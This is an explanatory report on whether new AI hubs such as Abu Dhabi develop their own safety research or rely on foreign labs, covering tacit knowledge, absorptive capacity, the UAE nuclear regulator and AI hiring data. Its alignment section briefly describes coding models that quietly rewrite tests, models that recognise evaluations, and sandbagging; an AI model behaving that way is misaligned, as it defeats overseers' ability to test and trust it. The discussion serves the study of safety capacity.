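# Do New AI Hubs Develop Their Own Safety Research or Depend on Foreign Labs?

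## New AI hubs and what safety capacity means

Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), gained its first university devoted to artificial intelligence in 2019. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, calls the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) the first graduate-level university in the world for the field. In September 2026 the university's Institute of Foundation Models, then sixteen months old, released K2 Horizon, a family of AI models whose largest member has 375 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). In its launch announcement, MBZUAI (2026) lists offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, which are meant to draw staff from the leading AI centres. Some of those staff moved to the Gulf, while others work for Abu Dhabi without having moved.

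The institute published the finished models with their code and training data. Because anyone can download these models and copies can't be recalled, it matters who checks such a model for danger before release and where the methods for checking it come from. Several countries have built up AI quickly by hiring experienced model builders from abroad. These countries may also develop their own safety research, or they may continue to rely on foreign laboratories and evaluators.

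### What makes a place a frontier AI hub

A frontier AI hub is a place with the money, computing power and staff to train large general-purpose models that come close to the best. MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, presents its largest model as a competitor to the leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the skill. If the university's description is right, Abu Dhabi is near the frontier but still behind it.

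The Gulf states can buy most of what a hub needs. Alexander puts the assets of their sovereign wealth funds at more than $5 trillion, and in November 2025 the US government licensed exports of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to two Gulf companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia. Gulf governments have also brought in foreign technicians since the start of the oil era. Now in demand is capability talent, the researchers and engineers who make models more capable.

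*The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026) scores the UAE at 17.5 out of 25 for AI readiness, which makes it an "advanced" AI power, below the "frontier" band. The five headings are strategic vision, governance capacity, human capital, innovation ecosystem and industrial capacity. Judging by these headings, a country could earn most of the points without employing anyone who studies whether its models are safe.

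### Model building and three kinds of safety work

Capability work includes gathering data, choosing a design for the network, training it on a great many chips and then refining it. *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on an earlier model from Abu Dhabi, describes further capability work by the institute's K2 Team, which built domain knowledge, reasoning, long-document handling and the use of software tools into training from start to finish. The team also measured the model's capabilities against Qwen, a Chinese model family.

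Bengio and colleagues limit the Singapore Consensus to research that makes AI trustworthy rather than "merely more powerful". This distinction is sensible but blurry, because a model that follows instructions better is both safer and easier to sell. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the obvious definition, that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, fits poorly with how the field's own researchers and organisations talk. A reader can therefore learn little from a count of "safety staff" or "safety papers" that doesn't specify the kind of safety.

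Content safety is work on whether a model refuses harmful requests and handles sensitive subjects properly. A tester might ask a chatbot, in Gulf Arabic, how to forge a residence permit, and record whether it refuses. The tester might then ask a pharmacist's question about overdoses and record whether the answer is useful. A few thousand such prompts make a respectable test. Local staff have an advantage in writing them, because safety tests that work across many languages are still lacking. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, lists them among the field's persistent gaps.

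A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or act dangerously on its own. Because an attacker might get around a model's refusals, evaluators need to know what the model could do without them. One method is the uplift study, which measures how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it. Researchers might give two groups of novices the same laboratory problem, one with the model and the other with a search engine, and compare how far each group gets. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after their own testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. For open-weight models, testers also need to retrain a copy for harm, as an attacker would, and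 then test that copy. This work requires biologists and security specialists as well as programmers.

Alignment research is work on making a model's goals and behavior match what its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. For example, a coding model told to make a broken program pass its tests can repair the program or quietly rewrite the tests. Alignment researchers study which it does and why, whether it does the same when there is no sign of supervision, and what training would change the behavior. They have no settled method for answering these questions. When the evaluation group Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output mentioned the likelihood of a test so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of alignment.

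That problem affects the other kinds of testing too. A model that recognises a test might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, so a reassuring result on biological weapons could be meaningless. A hub that works only on content safety would have no way to notice this. Yet a new hub has most reason to start with content safety, because the prompts are cheap, customers care about the result, and failures show up in people's screenshots. Alignment research can take years without improving the product. A hub may well be strong in content safety and do no alignment research, and readers could not tell this from its brochures about responsible AI.

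### The culture behind the research

"Safety research culture" refers to what surrounds safety tests: the problems researchers choose, the methods they share, their standing to object to a release, and a career path that makes safety a reasonable life's work. A company can download a safety benchmark in an afternoon, but it is harder to find a young researcher committed to a career studying deceptive models, or a manager who will delay a launch because that researcher is worried.

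Such a culture already exists, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how people enter it. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, and applications have risen about twentyfold in three years. Researchers often publish first on LessWrong, an online forum, because journals and conferences are too slow for them. Much of the money comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. Standing to object looks like the weakest part of this culture, even in London and the Bay Area. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer of an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers for anything unflattering. Researchers who struggle to publish a finding may not be able to stop a product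 either.

Shazeda Ahmed, a scholar of technology and politics who had previously worked on China, studied the AI safety community from outside. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) call it an epistemic community, meaning a group with clearly defined shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They trace its ideas to effective altruism, longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices) and the study of threats to human existence. They follow those ideas through four ways the community reproduces itself: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

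Some people joined the AI safety community for reasons other than belief in its ideas. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), Ahmed described computer science professors who took a grant to get out of a term's teaching and did not look into the ideas behind the funding. Others told Ahmed that they disagreed with parts of the philosophy but enjoyed being around the people involved. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed explained that many had trained in computing, mathematics or engineering and had read the same few books. They built quickly on one another's work without peer review.

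Ahmed criticizes the community as insular and often reluctant to discuss its funding, and argues that it draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring software and wrongful arrests after a false face match. In a later interview, UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed argued that governments should consult experts on the social side of AI as much as technical experts, "if not first". The objection most relevant to a new hub, raised in the conversation with Hendrix, is that ideas exported from the United States and grafted onto other places "will inevitably cause problems", and that Americans seldom ask how non-Western societies approach the same questions.

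Some of these arguments have held up better than others. In 2024 Ahmed played down the biological threat, arguing that weapons instructions had been on the internet since its beginnings. By mid-2026 the Singapore Consensus reported that models had beaten PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biochemical misuse, and that several developers could no longer rule out a high risk. Beating experts on a benchmark is not the same as enabling an attack, but the worry is no longer fringe speculation. The charge of insularity holds up well, and people much closer to the field now make it. Transformer's article describes a small, homogeneous community in which a few ideas escape proper scrutiny, even though the publication's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the largest funders of AI safety. The article acknowledges that this closeness helps people work fast.

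A hub's resemblance to Berkeley should not count toward its safety capacity. A hub could run its safety work through a university or a regulator, care more about fraud in Arabic than about scheming AI systems, and still have people who can find a dangerous flaw and stop a release. Another could fund a fellowship and host a conference without having such people.

### Five questions for telling capacity from dependence

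Lists of participants will not settle the matter. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Singapore Consensus, among them staff of G42, the Chinese company Alibaba, and the Korean and Japanese AI safety institutes (government-backed bodies that test advanced models or study their risks). That is good evidence of contact and weak evidence of anything more. It works better to take one piece of safety work at a time, for instance a test of a single model for a single danger, and ask:

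1. Who chose the problem? Staff in Abu Dhabi might study a weakness because they saw their own model fail, or because it appears on a foreign partner's checklist.
2. Who made the method? Borrowing is normal in science. But developers game AI benchmarks and models outgrow them, so a hub that cannot repair or replace a test needs a fresh supply from abroad every year or so.
3. Who ran the test? The result depends heavily on the tools the testers give the model and on how hard they push it. Running a borrowed test well is itself a skill, and paying a foreign firm to run it does little to build that skill at home.
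4. Who can act on the result? Somebody has to be able to delay or change a release. The UAE's 2024 charter on AI sets out twelve ethical priorities, and Ray and colleagues point out that it is non-binding and has no enforcement mechanism.
5. Would the work continue if the foreign partner left? The partner may be a laboratory, a contractor or a handful of senior recruits.

Citizenship is a poor measure of the last of these. Expatriates make up 89 percent of the UAE's population, so counting only citizens would show almost no local capacity in any field. An Egyptian or French researcher who settles in Abu Dhabi and trains successors adds to local capacity, while an Emirati who sends a model to California for testing does not. But expatriates can leave. Ray and colleagues see a long-term risk if the country fails to keep its recruits or if competition for them intensifies. The war that began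 in February 2026, in which Iran retaliated against American-operated data centres in the Gulf, has made departures more plausible.

Few countries could answer "we did" to every question, and it is not clear that they should want to. Bengio and colleagues compare safety research to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus share safety information while competing for sales. A small country that uses a good British test may be spending its money wisely. Dependence becomes a problem when the foreign provider withdraws, when the test misses something specific to the local model, or when nobody in the country can tell a good result from a bad one.

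### The places compared

| Place | Main source of talent | Main model builders | Public safety body, or nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Recruits from abroad | MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models, G42, Technology Innovation Institute | Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (Abu Dhabi; a policy body) |
| Saudi Arabia | Recruits from abroad, with large training schemes at home | HUMAIN | Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority |
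| Singapore | Local universities and recruits from abroad | AI Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute |
| United Kingdom | Universities, London laboratories and recruits from abroad | Google DeepMind (American-owned) | AI Security Institute |
| South Korea | Mainly domestic | LG AI Research, Naver | Korea AI Safety Institute |
| Japan | Mainly domestic | NTT, Preferred Networks | Japan AI Safety Institute |
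| India | Mainly domestic, with heavy emigration | Sarvam AI | IndiaAI Safety Institute |
| France | Mainly domestic, including veterans of American companies' Paris laboratories | Mistral AI | National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI |
| China | Mainly domestic, with returnees | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | China AI Safety and Development Association |

The UAE is the main case because it combines heavy reliance on foreign recruits with large models of its own. Saudi Arabia, which started later, helps to show whether the pattern is Emirati or common to the Gulf. Its sovereign wealth fund launched the company HUMAIN in May 2025, and HUMAIN took over ALLaM, an Arabic model, from the state data authority. Singapore's models are smaller and serve Southeast Asian languages, but its government has twice brought scientists together to agree on priorities for safety research. It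 is therefore a useful case for examining whether a country can have safety capacity without a frontier model.

The other six countries are comparisons. Britain has an unusually large government body for testing AI, and an American company owns its leading laboratory. South Korea and Japan train models with mostly home-grown staff, which helps separate the effects of hiring foreign staff from those of distance from California. India sends engineers to laboratories abroad. In France, American companies opened research offices years before some of their staff left to found Mistral, so foreign employers trained the founders of the country's leading AI company. China is the hardest test of whether safety research depends on foreign laboratories, because its companies make some of the world's strongest open-weight models with little help from American laboratories or evaluators. If safety research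 can develop without that help, it should be visible there.

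## How research practices pass from one place to another

A new hub can download a lot of AI safety research, including papers, test questions and the code that runs them. How useful these are to the hub depends on how much of their skill the authors managed to write down. Sociologists asked the same question about laboratory science half a century ago, and one of the clearest answers came from physicists trying to copy a laser.

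### Tacit knowledge and the TEA laser

The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser is a carbon dioxide laser that works at ordinary air pressure. Earlier gas lasers ran at about half an atmosphere or less, because an electric current in denser gas tends to collapse into a spark instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this by using pulses too short for a spark to form and sending them across the laser's axis rather than along it. It had a working model in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. The device was small and cheap. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) put the cost at £500 to £2,000 and judged that anybody who had built a simple version could build another in a few days.

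People who had never built the laser found it much harder to build. In the summer of 1971 Harry Collins, a sociologist at the University of Bath, interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. Nobody he interviewed had succeeded using only written sources, including unpublished drafts and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had telephoned or visited a place with a working laser, sometimes repeatedly, or had exchanged staff with one. Four of the twelve transfers of knowledge he traced involved someone moving between laboratories for a fellowship, a student placement or a period of work.

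Some of the gaps in the papers were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that the information in an article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Visitors to other laboratories got truthful answers but weren't told about anything they hadn't thought to ask. Secrecy explains only part of the problem, because the builders did not fully understand their own machines. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. A second laboratory found the machining impossible and lost perhaps six months over it. A third built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

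Collins twice heard of people who had tried to learn to build the laser from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and who had failed. Every laboratory that taught another had a working laser of its own. This may be the study's most useful finding for a new AI hub, because it is evidence against learning to test models from consultants who know the literature but have never run a test.

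Access to a working laser depended partly on having something to trade. Nearly every laboratory preferred to help those who could return the favour, and the British universities mostly kept their progress from one another. The exception was a government laboratory, which Collins calls Grimbledon, that helped almost anyone. According to Collins, it was too far ahead to fear competition from universities. Even Grimbledon became harder to reach as it received more enquiries.

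Collins left open the possibility that someone could build the laser from published instructions alone. A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and one American laboratory set out to follow it, but began by telephoning the authors. Collins (2001) defines tacit knowledge as abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but that nobody has put into formulas, diagrams or instructions, whether or not somebody could. This definition allows for some tacit knowledge to be written down later. The evidence is also narrow. Collins admitted that a new experimental field suited the argument unusually well, and Pinch (2013) has questioned some of Collins's examples of tacit knowledge and the conclusions Collins drew from them.

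A test of an AI model should be easier to transfer than a laser's electrodes, because it is largely code, and code that runs in Berkeley will run in Abu Dhabi. But it is harder to tell whether the test has worked. The physicists who had missed something found out when they switched on the laser and got no beam. A badly run test of a dangerous ability produces a low score, just as a harmless model does, so an evaluator could go on making the same mistake for years.

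### Absorptive capacity

Collins noticed that laboratories with more relevant expertise needed fewer visits. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), the American management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal develop a theory about this kind of difference. They define absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it commercially, and they argue that it depends mostly on what the firm already knows. The same holds for individuals. In one experiment they cite, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did.

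A simplified version of their model shows why a firm's own research matters so much. Let R be the firm's research, S the knowledge that leaks out of its rivals, and U the useful knowledge that universities and government laboratories produce. What the firm ends up knowing is roughly

K = R + a(R) × (S + U)

where a is absorptive capacity, a fraction between 0 and 1 that rises with R. Research therefore pays twice, once through its own discoveries and once through the share of other people's discoveries that the firm can use. A firm that does no research gains little from outside, however much S and U grow. The exception is knowledge that needs no expertise, where a is high whatever the firm does. Research matters most where learning is hardest, which for Cohen and Levinthal means fields that are complex, move fast, build on their own earlier findings and leave much unwritten. AI safety fits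 most of that description.

To test the model, Cohen and Levinthal combined a survey of research managers with spending figures for 1,719 business units in American manufacturing. If firms do research partly to learn, they should spend more where outside knowledge is harder to absorb. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that basic science is harder to absorb than applied science because it isn't aimed at a firm's particular problems. Spending rose with the relevance of basic sciences to an industry and fell slightly with the relevance of applied ones (the coefficients were 0.189 and −0.080). Computer science, which they had classed as applied, behaved more like a basic science, perhaps because it was advancing so quickly. The results cover only what firms spent, so they don't show directly how much anybody learned.

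Hiring is the obvious shortcut, and the Gulf states have used it to build models. Cohen and Levinthal expect it to work only partly. New technical staff take a long time to become useful because much of what they need to know is specific to the firm, such as its routines, its problems, and who can help with what. Having one expert read the outside literature for everybody else is also not enough, since colleagues must know enough to understand the expert. A laboratory could therefore recruit well-known alignment researchers and find that nobody who trains its models can use their advice.

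Starting late may also discourage later investment. A firm without expertise in a field doesn't notice the signs that the field is becoming important, so it sees no reason to invest. If it notices later, catching up is more expensive. Cohen and Levinthal call the result "lockout". They derive it from their model and do not test it. The effect should be weaker in a field whose methods are often replaced, because a latecomer has less to catch up on. AI safety is partly such a field, since old tests keep becoming inadequate for new models.

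A hub with many capability researchers also starts with some relevant skills. People who can train a large model can also retrain a copy for harmful uses and recognize when training goes wrong. Under this theory, they should learn some alignment methods faster than a ministry would, but they would have no such advantage in judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

### Isomorphic mimicry

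Collins's physicists wanted a working laser, and Cohen and Levinthal's firms wanted profits, but some organisations get most of what they want by looking competent. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) uses the term "isomorphic mimicry" for adopting the outward form of successful organisations elsewhere, which hides that the work isn't getting done.

Their examples come from poor countries and foreign aid. In the Solomon Islands, an international mission produced a state-of-the-art courthouse costing millions of dollars. Courts used it twice in its first year while a backlog of 800 cases grew. Mozambique reformed its public finances until only two African countries scored higher on the donors' criteria, but its average grade was a B for laws and formal procedures and a C for practice. In parts of rural India, researchers found 48 percent of teachers absent in 1996.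 The government then launched a national programme with bigger budgets, better buildings and more training. When researchers went back in 2008, their preliminary figure was again 48 percent.

An organisation can earn its standing through results or by resembling an admired organisation. Where funders count new laws and training sessions, resemblance is the easier route, and an organisation can take it without anyone being dishonest. Outsiders may then assume the new organisation is as capable as the one it resembles and give it work it can't yet do, which Pritchett and colleagues call premature load bearing. An AI institute with ten staff and a mandate to test every frontier model would be in that position.

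The theory needs some care when applied to Singapore and the UAE, since both can run basic institutions such as courts, and Singapore is at the top of the scale Pritchett and colleagues use to measure state capability. The incentive still applies, because a company that wants foreign chips, partners or customers has to reassure people who will mostly see its documents. Pritchett and colleagues also exempt problems with a technical solution that works everywhere, such as a vaccine. A set of test questions about dangerous chemistry is a little like a vaccine, because a hub can copy it and use it. But deciding whether a model is hiding an ability, or whether to hold back a release, requires local judgement every time.

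Copying a form can also be the first step towards doing the work. Pritchett and colleagues consider a version of this objection, asking whether any country has developed without modern bureaucracies. They answer that successful countries have organised themselves in very different ways. The Netherlands, for instance, gets good results in education by funding students to attend schools of their choice instead of running the schools from a central ministry. That shows that no particular form is necessary, but a form could still be useful. An agency with a name and a budget can hire people. A company that publishes a frontier safety framework (a policy saying which model abilities would trigger which safeguards), as G42 has, gives its staff something to cite when they object to a release. Outsiders can tell an honest beginning from an empty gesture only by what the organisation does over the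 next few years.

### A precedent: nuclear regulation in the UAE

The UAE has already built one safety body quickly with foreign help. It had no nuclear power when it published a policy on developing it in April 2008. A 2009 law created the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR), and that December the state's new nuclear company chose a group led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation to build four reactors at Barakah. A year later, FANR had received the construction application for the first two. It also took over regulating medical and industrial radiation from five older regulators. In 2006, a mission from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that sets nuclear safety standards, had found that the law did not clearly define those regulators' roles.

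A larger mission, with thirteen senior experts from twelve countries, arrived in December 2011. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011) reports that the regulator, FANR, had 128 staff. It had recruited senior people from countries with long-established nuclear regulators to work alongside young Emiratis and train them. Three consortia of contractors, including American, French, German and Finnish organisations, supplied half the effort of reviewing the construction application, about 18 person-years.

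As well as borrowing people, FANR used some of the South Korean regulator's conclusions. FANR staff found that in about 60 percent of the application's sections, the design matched two reference reactors in South Korea and the Korean regulator had applied requirements that met FANR's own. FANR could rely on the Korean review for those sections and concentrate on the other 40 percent, which covered matters such as new technology and conditions specific to the UAE. FANR still made the decisions in the UAE. Its staff led each part of the review and were responsible for the final reports, and the law reserves every seat on its board for UAE nationals.

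The mission was satisfied on the whole and judged that FANR could act as an "intelligent customer", able to direct its contractors and question their work. But it called the high proportion of expatriates "also a vulnerability" and warned against relying too much on a few key people. It found that FANR had no explicit procedure for evaluating consultants' work on inspections, and had approved a radiotherapy machine before anyone inspected the site. The mission also asked how others would react if FANR delayed the reactors. FANR's managers replied that they would not compromise safety to meet the schedule, but in 2011 this commitment was still untested.

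The share of Emirati staff then rose. Gulf News' *Emiratis make up majority of nuclear regulator’s workforce* put it at 62 percent in 2016, and Emirates 24/7 put it at 66 percent of 241 employees in 2018. It reached 74 percent of 248 in 2022, according to TRENDS MENA's *Emiratis make up 74% of Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation workforce*. Rasheed's *76% of UAE’s nuclear regulation workforce comprises Emiratis* later reported 76 percent of 254, along with 47 safety inspections at Barakah during 2024. By early 2026 the share was 79 percent of 245 (Aletihad, 2026). The total hardly changed after 2018, so the number of foreign staff must have fallen from about 82 to about 51.

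FANR had worked towards this. Viktorsson (2021), writing as FANR's director general in *Emirati Nuclear Experts leading UAE's future nuclear energy*, said Emirati expertise had been a priority from the first day. By 2011 a programme with Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi had 166 students, who had to work for FANR or the nuclear company for five years after graduating. FANR also ran its own year-long course for engineers and physicists. Gulf News' *Third batch of engineers, physicists complete one-year intensive development programme* reported seven graduates from one intake.

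These figures come from FANR and count all staff, so they cannot show who does the hardest technical work. Still, they are consistent with a regulator that used foreign staff to train their successors. Research came much later than inspection. FANR launched its programme to fund national research in 2025, sixteen years after its founding, and Aletihad lists five projects for 2026.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

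FANR had far more to draw on than an AI hub has. The law required it to consider the IAEA's safety standards, and its instructions to reviewers referred to a plan that the American regulator already used. Nobody has written an equivalent for AI models. The UAE had also joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, under which it presented a national report to the other members in April 2011 and owed them another on the lessons of the Fukushima accident. No treaty requires governments to report to one another in this way on the AI models that companies train on their territory.

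The biggest difference between the nuclear and AI cases is probably that South Korea's experienced regulator had already reviewed the reactor design the UAE bought for Barakah. Abu Dhabi's own AI models, such as K2 Horizon, have no foreign equivalent whose safety review a UAE AI regulator could use. The reactors will also stay much the same for decades, while an AI evaluator faces a new model every few months.

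FANR's record is therefore an optimistic guide to what an AI hub might achieve. Even with standards, a treaty and a reference plant, it needed contractors for half of its first major review. AI is easier in one respect because it needs fewer people. The UAE expected its nuclear programme to need 2,300 qualified staff by 2020, whereas a few dozen people could form a serious team for testing models.

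### What each account predicts for AI hubs

If Collins is right, the hubs that can run difficult safety tests will be those whose staff have run them before or have spent months working beside people who have. Career histories and the author lists of papers should show this pattern. The prediction fails if a team without such contact, working from published methods, finds a serious flaw in a model and other laboratories confirm it. China is a good place to look for such a team, although a team with a researcher who trained in California before returning home would still fit Collins's account.

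Cohen and Levinthal's theory implies that late money buys less. Among hubs with similar budgets, the ones that began their own safety research earliest should be the ones that correct and extend foreign methods. Joint projects should leave little behind in a partner that does no research itself. A hub that started late, hired a team and was improving on imported methods within about two years would count heavily against the theory. (Cohen and Levinthal give no figure, so the two years are a judgement.)

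A hub that was only mimicking safety research would have policies, institutes and declarations, but few published test results, no unfavorable findings about its own models and no releases delayed by tests. This gap between documents and work should be widest where the intended readers are foreign. Published failures or a launch stopped by safety staff would count against mimicry. A gap in the first year or two is not evidence either way, because people who regard copying as a first step also expect one, though they expect it to close. Two years after its founding, FANR, the UAE's nuclear regulator, was already inspecting factories in South Korea and sending questions back to the applicant.

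If a hub brings several experienced safety researchers into a company that has never done safety research, Collins's evidence suggests that the newcomers could soon have good tests running. Cohen and Levinthal's theory, however, implies that it would be a long time before the people who train the models could use the results.

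## Who is hired, and for what work

Both predictions assume that a hub hires experienced safety researchers. The UAE and Saudi Arabia clearly attract people who work on AI, and there are decent figures for how many, although the definition of an AI worker varies between datasets. There is much less evidence about safety staff, and most of it comes from job adverts.

### How many AI specialists move to the hubs

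The broadest count uses LinkedIn profiles. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, subtracts the number of AI specialists who left a country from the number who moved there, for every 10,000 LinkedIn members in that country. By this measure, the UAE gained 4.40 specialists in 2025, more than anywhere else in the chart except Luxembourg. Saudi Arabia gained 1.77 and Singapore 1.36, both slightly more than the United States at 1.22. The previous edition's figures were slightly lower for the Gulf countries, at 4.1 for the UAE and 1.61 for Saudi Arabia, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia & UAE surge ahead in global AI talent race*.

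LinkedIn defines "specialist" broadly, including anyone who has ever held an AI job or has added at least two "AI engineering" skills to a profile. In its appendix, Stanford HAI gives "custom GPTs" and "AI productivity" as examples of fast-growing skills of this kind, so a marketing manager in Dubai who has built a couple of chatbots could qualify. LinkedIn counts a move when the location on a profile changes. The exact numbers are also uncertain, because a second chart in the same chapter gives different values for 2025 (6.52 for the UAE, 2.02 for Saudi Arabia and 0.90 for Singapore). The order of the three countries is more reliable, since it is the same in both charts.

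The data company Zeki uses a narrower count, based on people with visible AI output such as papers, datasets or new models. Stanford HAI uses Zeki's data to count what it calls top AI authors and inventors. Singapore has about twice as many of them as either Gulf state, and about four times as many per capita as the UAE (110 per 100,000 inhabitants against 28).

| Measure, 2025 | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Singapore |
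|---|---|---|---|
| Net inflow of AI talent per 10,000 LinkedIn members (main chart) | 4.40 | 1.77 | 1.36 |
| The same measure (second chart) | 6.52 | 2.02 | 0.90 |
| Top AI authors and inventors (Zeki) | 3,090 | 3,430 | 6,610 |
| Net flow of authors and inventors, 12-month average (Zeki) | +2.58 | +3.08 | −2.58 |

The values in the bottom row look like monthly averages of head counts, in which case the UAE gained about 31 authors and inventors over the year, Saudi Arabia gained 37 and Singapore lost 31. These numbers are small given the talk of a global contest for talent. LinkedIn's data show a gain for Singapore instead. Both datasets could be right, since Singapore may be gaining people who apply AI while losing a few who invent it. But 31 people are less than half a percent of Singapore's total, and one new laboratory could turn the loss into a gain.

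The UAE's inflow is large partly because it started from a small base. The share of LinkedIn members in the UAE with AI skills grew 121 percent between 2019 and 2025, the fastest growth Stanford HAI records. That share still reached only about 0.7 percent, compared with 1.8 percent in Singapore. Ray and colleagues cite another Stanford index that ranks the UAE 22nd of 24 countries for concentration of AI talent.

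Neither LinkedIn's figures nor Zeki's give nationality. *Talent in, Talent out* (Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni, 2026), a study for the European think tank interface, comes closest by treating the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin. In September 2025, 33.4 percent of the UAE's AI workforce had a first degree from India, up from 28.2 percent a year earlier. In Singapore, the share with a first degree from China fell from 15.3 to 10.8 percent. Pal and colleagues justify their method by noting that only 8 percent of bachelor's students in rich countries study abroad. This method probably works less well in the UAE, where many foreigners grew up locally and some then went to university in their parents' country.

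Eric Xing, the president of MBZUAI, came from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), Saudi Arabia's main research university, recruited Jürgen Schmidhuber from Switzerland in 2021 to lead its AI initiative. Both senior hires are well-known machine-learning researchers, but neither made his name in safety.

Attracting workers and retaining them are separate problems. Boston Consulting Group's (BCG's) *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) covers highly skilled workers in all fields, not just AI. It puts the UAE's intake of these workers at nearly 194,000 and ranks Saudi Arabia first among major destinations for retaining them. In June 2026, BCG thought it was too early to tell how the war in the region would affect these numbers.

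None of these datasets is enough to answer the question about safety. Pal and colleagues come closest to sorting people by the work they do, with separate tiers for people who are only AI-literate, software and data professionals, and AI researchers and engineers. But the top tier would include both alignment researchers and engineers who work on making training cheaper.

### Counting safety posts

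To work out what share of a hub's research jobs are safety jobs, a researcher needs a list of vacancies and a rule for sorting them. A reasonable rule counts a job as safety work if its title or main duty is alignment, red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), or evaluating a model for danger. Testing how good a model is at mathematics would not count.

Jobera's *Ifm Us*, a page on a job-listing site, showed 47 open posts on 10 June 2026 at IFM, the MBZUAI institute behind the K2 models. All were on site. The list changes slowly. In the month to that date, the institute had added three posts and closed four, and the average advert had been up for 171 days. Simplify's *Institute of Foundation Models*, from another job site, listed 45 vacancies on 2 October. Simplify calls this a "hiring surge", although the number had hardly changed since June. It lists agents, world models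 (models that learn to simulate physical surroundings) and infrastructure as the areas of expansion.

Seven of the institute's adverts give a fair idea of the jobs:

- a full-stack software engineer and a data engineer, both on the June list;
- a research engineer for world models, in Institute of Foundation Models' *Research Engineer* (2026);
- a scientist for the same field, in MBZUAI's *Research Scientist*;
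- a language-model researcher, in MBZUAI's *Research Engineer*;
- a scientist to collect and clean training data, whom the Institute of Foundation Models wants for its data team;
- a head of engineering, in MBZUAI's *Head of Engineering*.

Under the rule above, none of the seven jobs is a safety post. The head of engineering would be responsible for systems that meet high standards of "scalability, safety, and performance" and should understand model safety, but safety is only one item in a long list of duties.

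Finding no safety posts among seven adverts is weak evidence that the institute isn't hiring for safety. If a tenth of its vacancies were safety posts, seven adverts drawn at random would include none almost half the time (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48). If a third were, the chance of missing them all would be about 6 percent. So a very large safety programme is unlikely, but a small one is possible. Even this is too confident, because the seven adverts aren't a random draw and several have no date. They also can't be used to judge hiring at the Technology Innovation Institute, G42, HUMAIN or KAUST. Each would need its own count, made on a single day from the employer's own site by someone who reads the duties as well as the titles.

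Another reason not to make too much of the zero is that related jobs are rare in the United States too. According to Stanford HAI, 0.05 percent of all American job adverts mention skills in AI ethics, governance and regulation, while 2.6 percent mention any AI skill. At that ratio, about one in fifty, a list of 45 AI vacancies would contain about one such post. The comparison is rough, since governance skills are not the same as safety research and most American employers don't train large models. A fairer comparison would be with the vacancies at a laboratory such as Anthropic, where safety is part of the company's purpose, or Mistral, which is closer to IFM in size.

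The American figure also relies on categories that were not designed for this question. Lightcast, the company that collects the adverts, counts a job as an AI job if the advert contains any of more than 300 skills, including ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. It has no heading for alignment, and it lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training a chatbot to behave as people want, under robotics.

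### Safety work without a safety title

Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* notes that its figures leave out roles that employers don't advertise online. These probably include many senior roles, since laboratories tend to approach well-known researchers directly. Job adverts also don't cover people already in post. One advert may lead to five hires or none, and an advert that has been up for six months may be a standing invitation to good candidates.

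Some safety work is also done by people with other job titles. In 2025, MBZUAI advertised for postdoctoral researchers who knew how to evaluate conversational systems for "coherence, relevance, safety", and preferred candidates with experience in language-model safety and alignment. Whoever was hired may well do content-safety testing as one of several tasks. IFM describes itself in its adverts as a laboratory for "building, understanding, using, and risk-managing foundation models", so managing risk is part of its mandate, and a modelling team could be doing it without a specialist. The problem with handling safety this way is that nobody's job depends on finding flaws.

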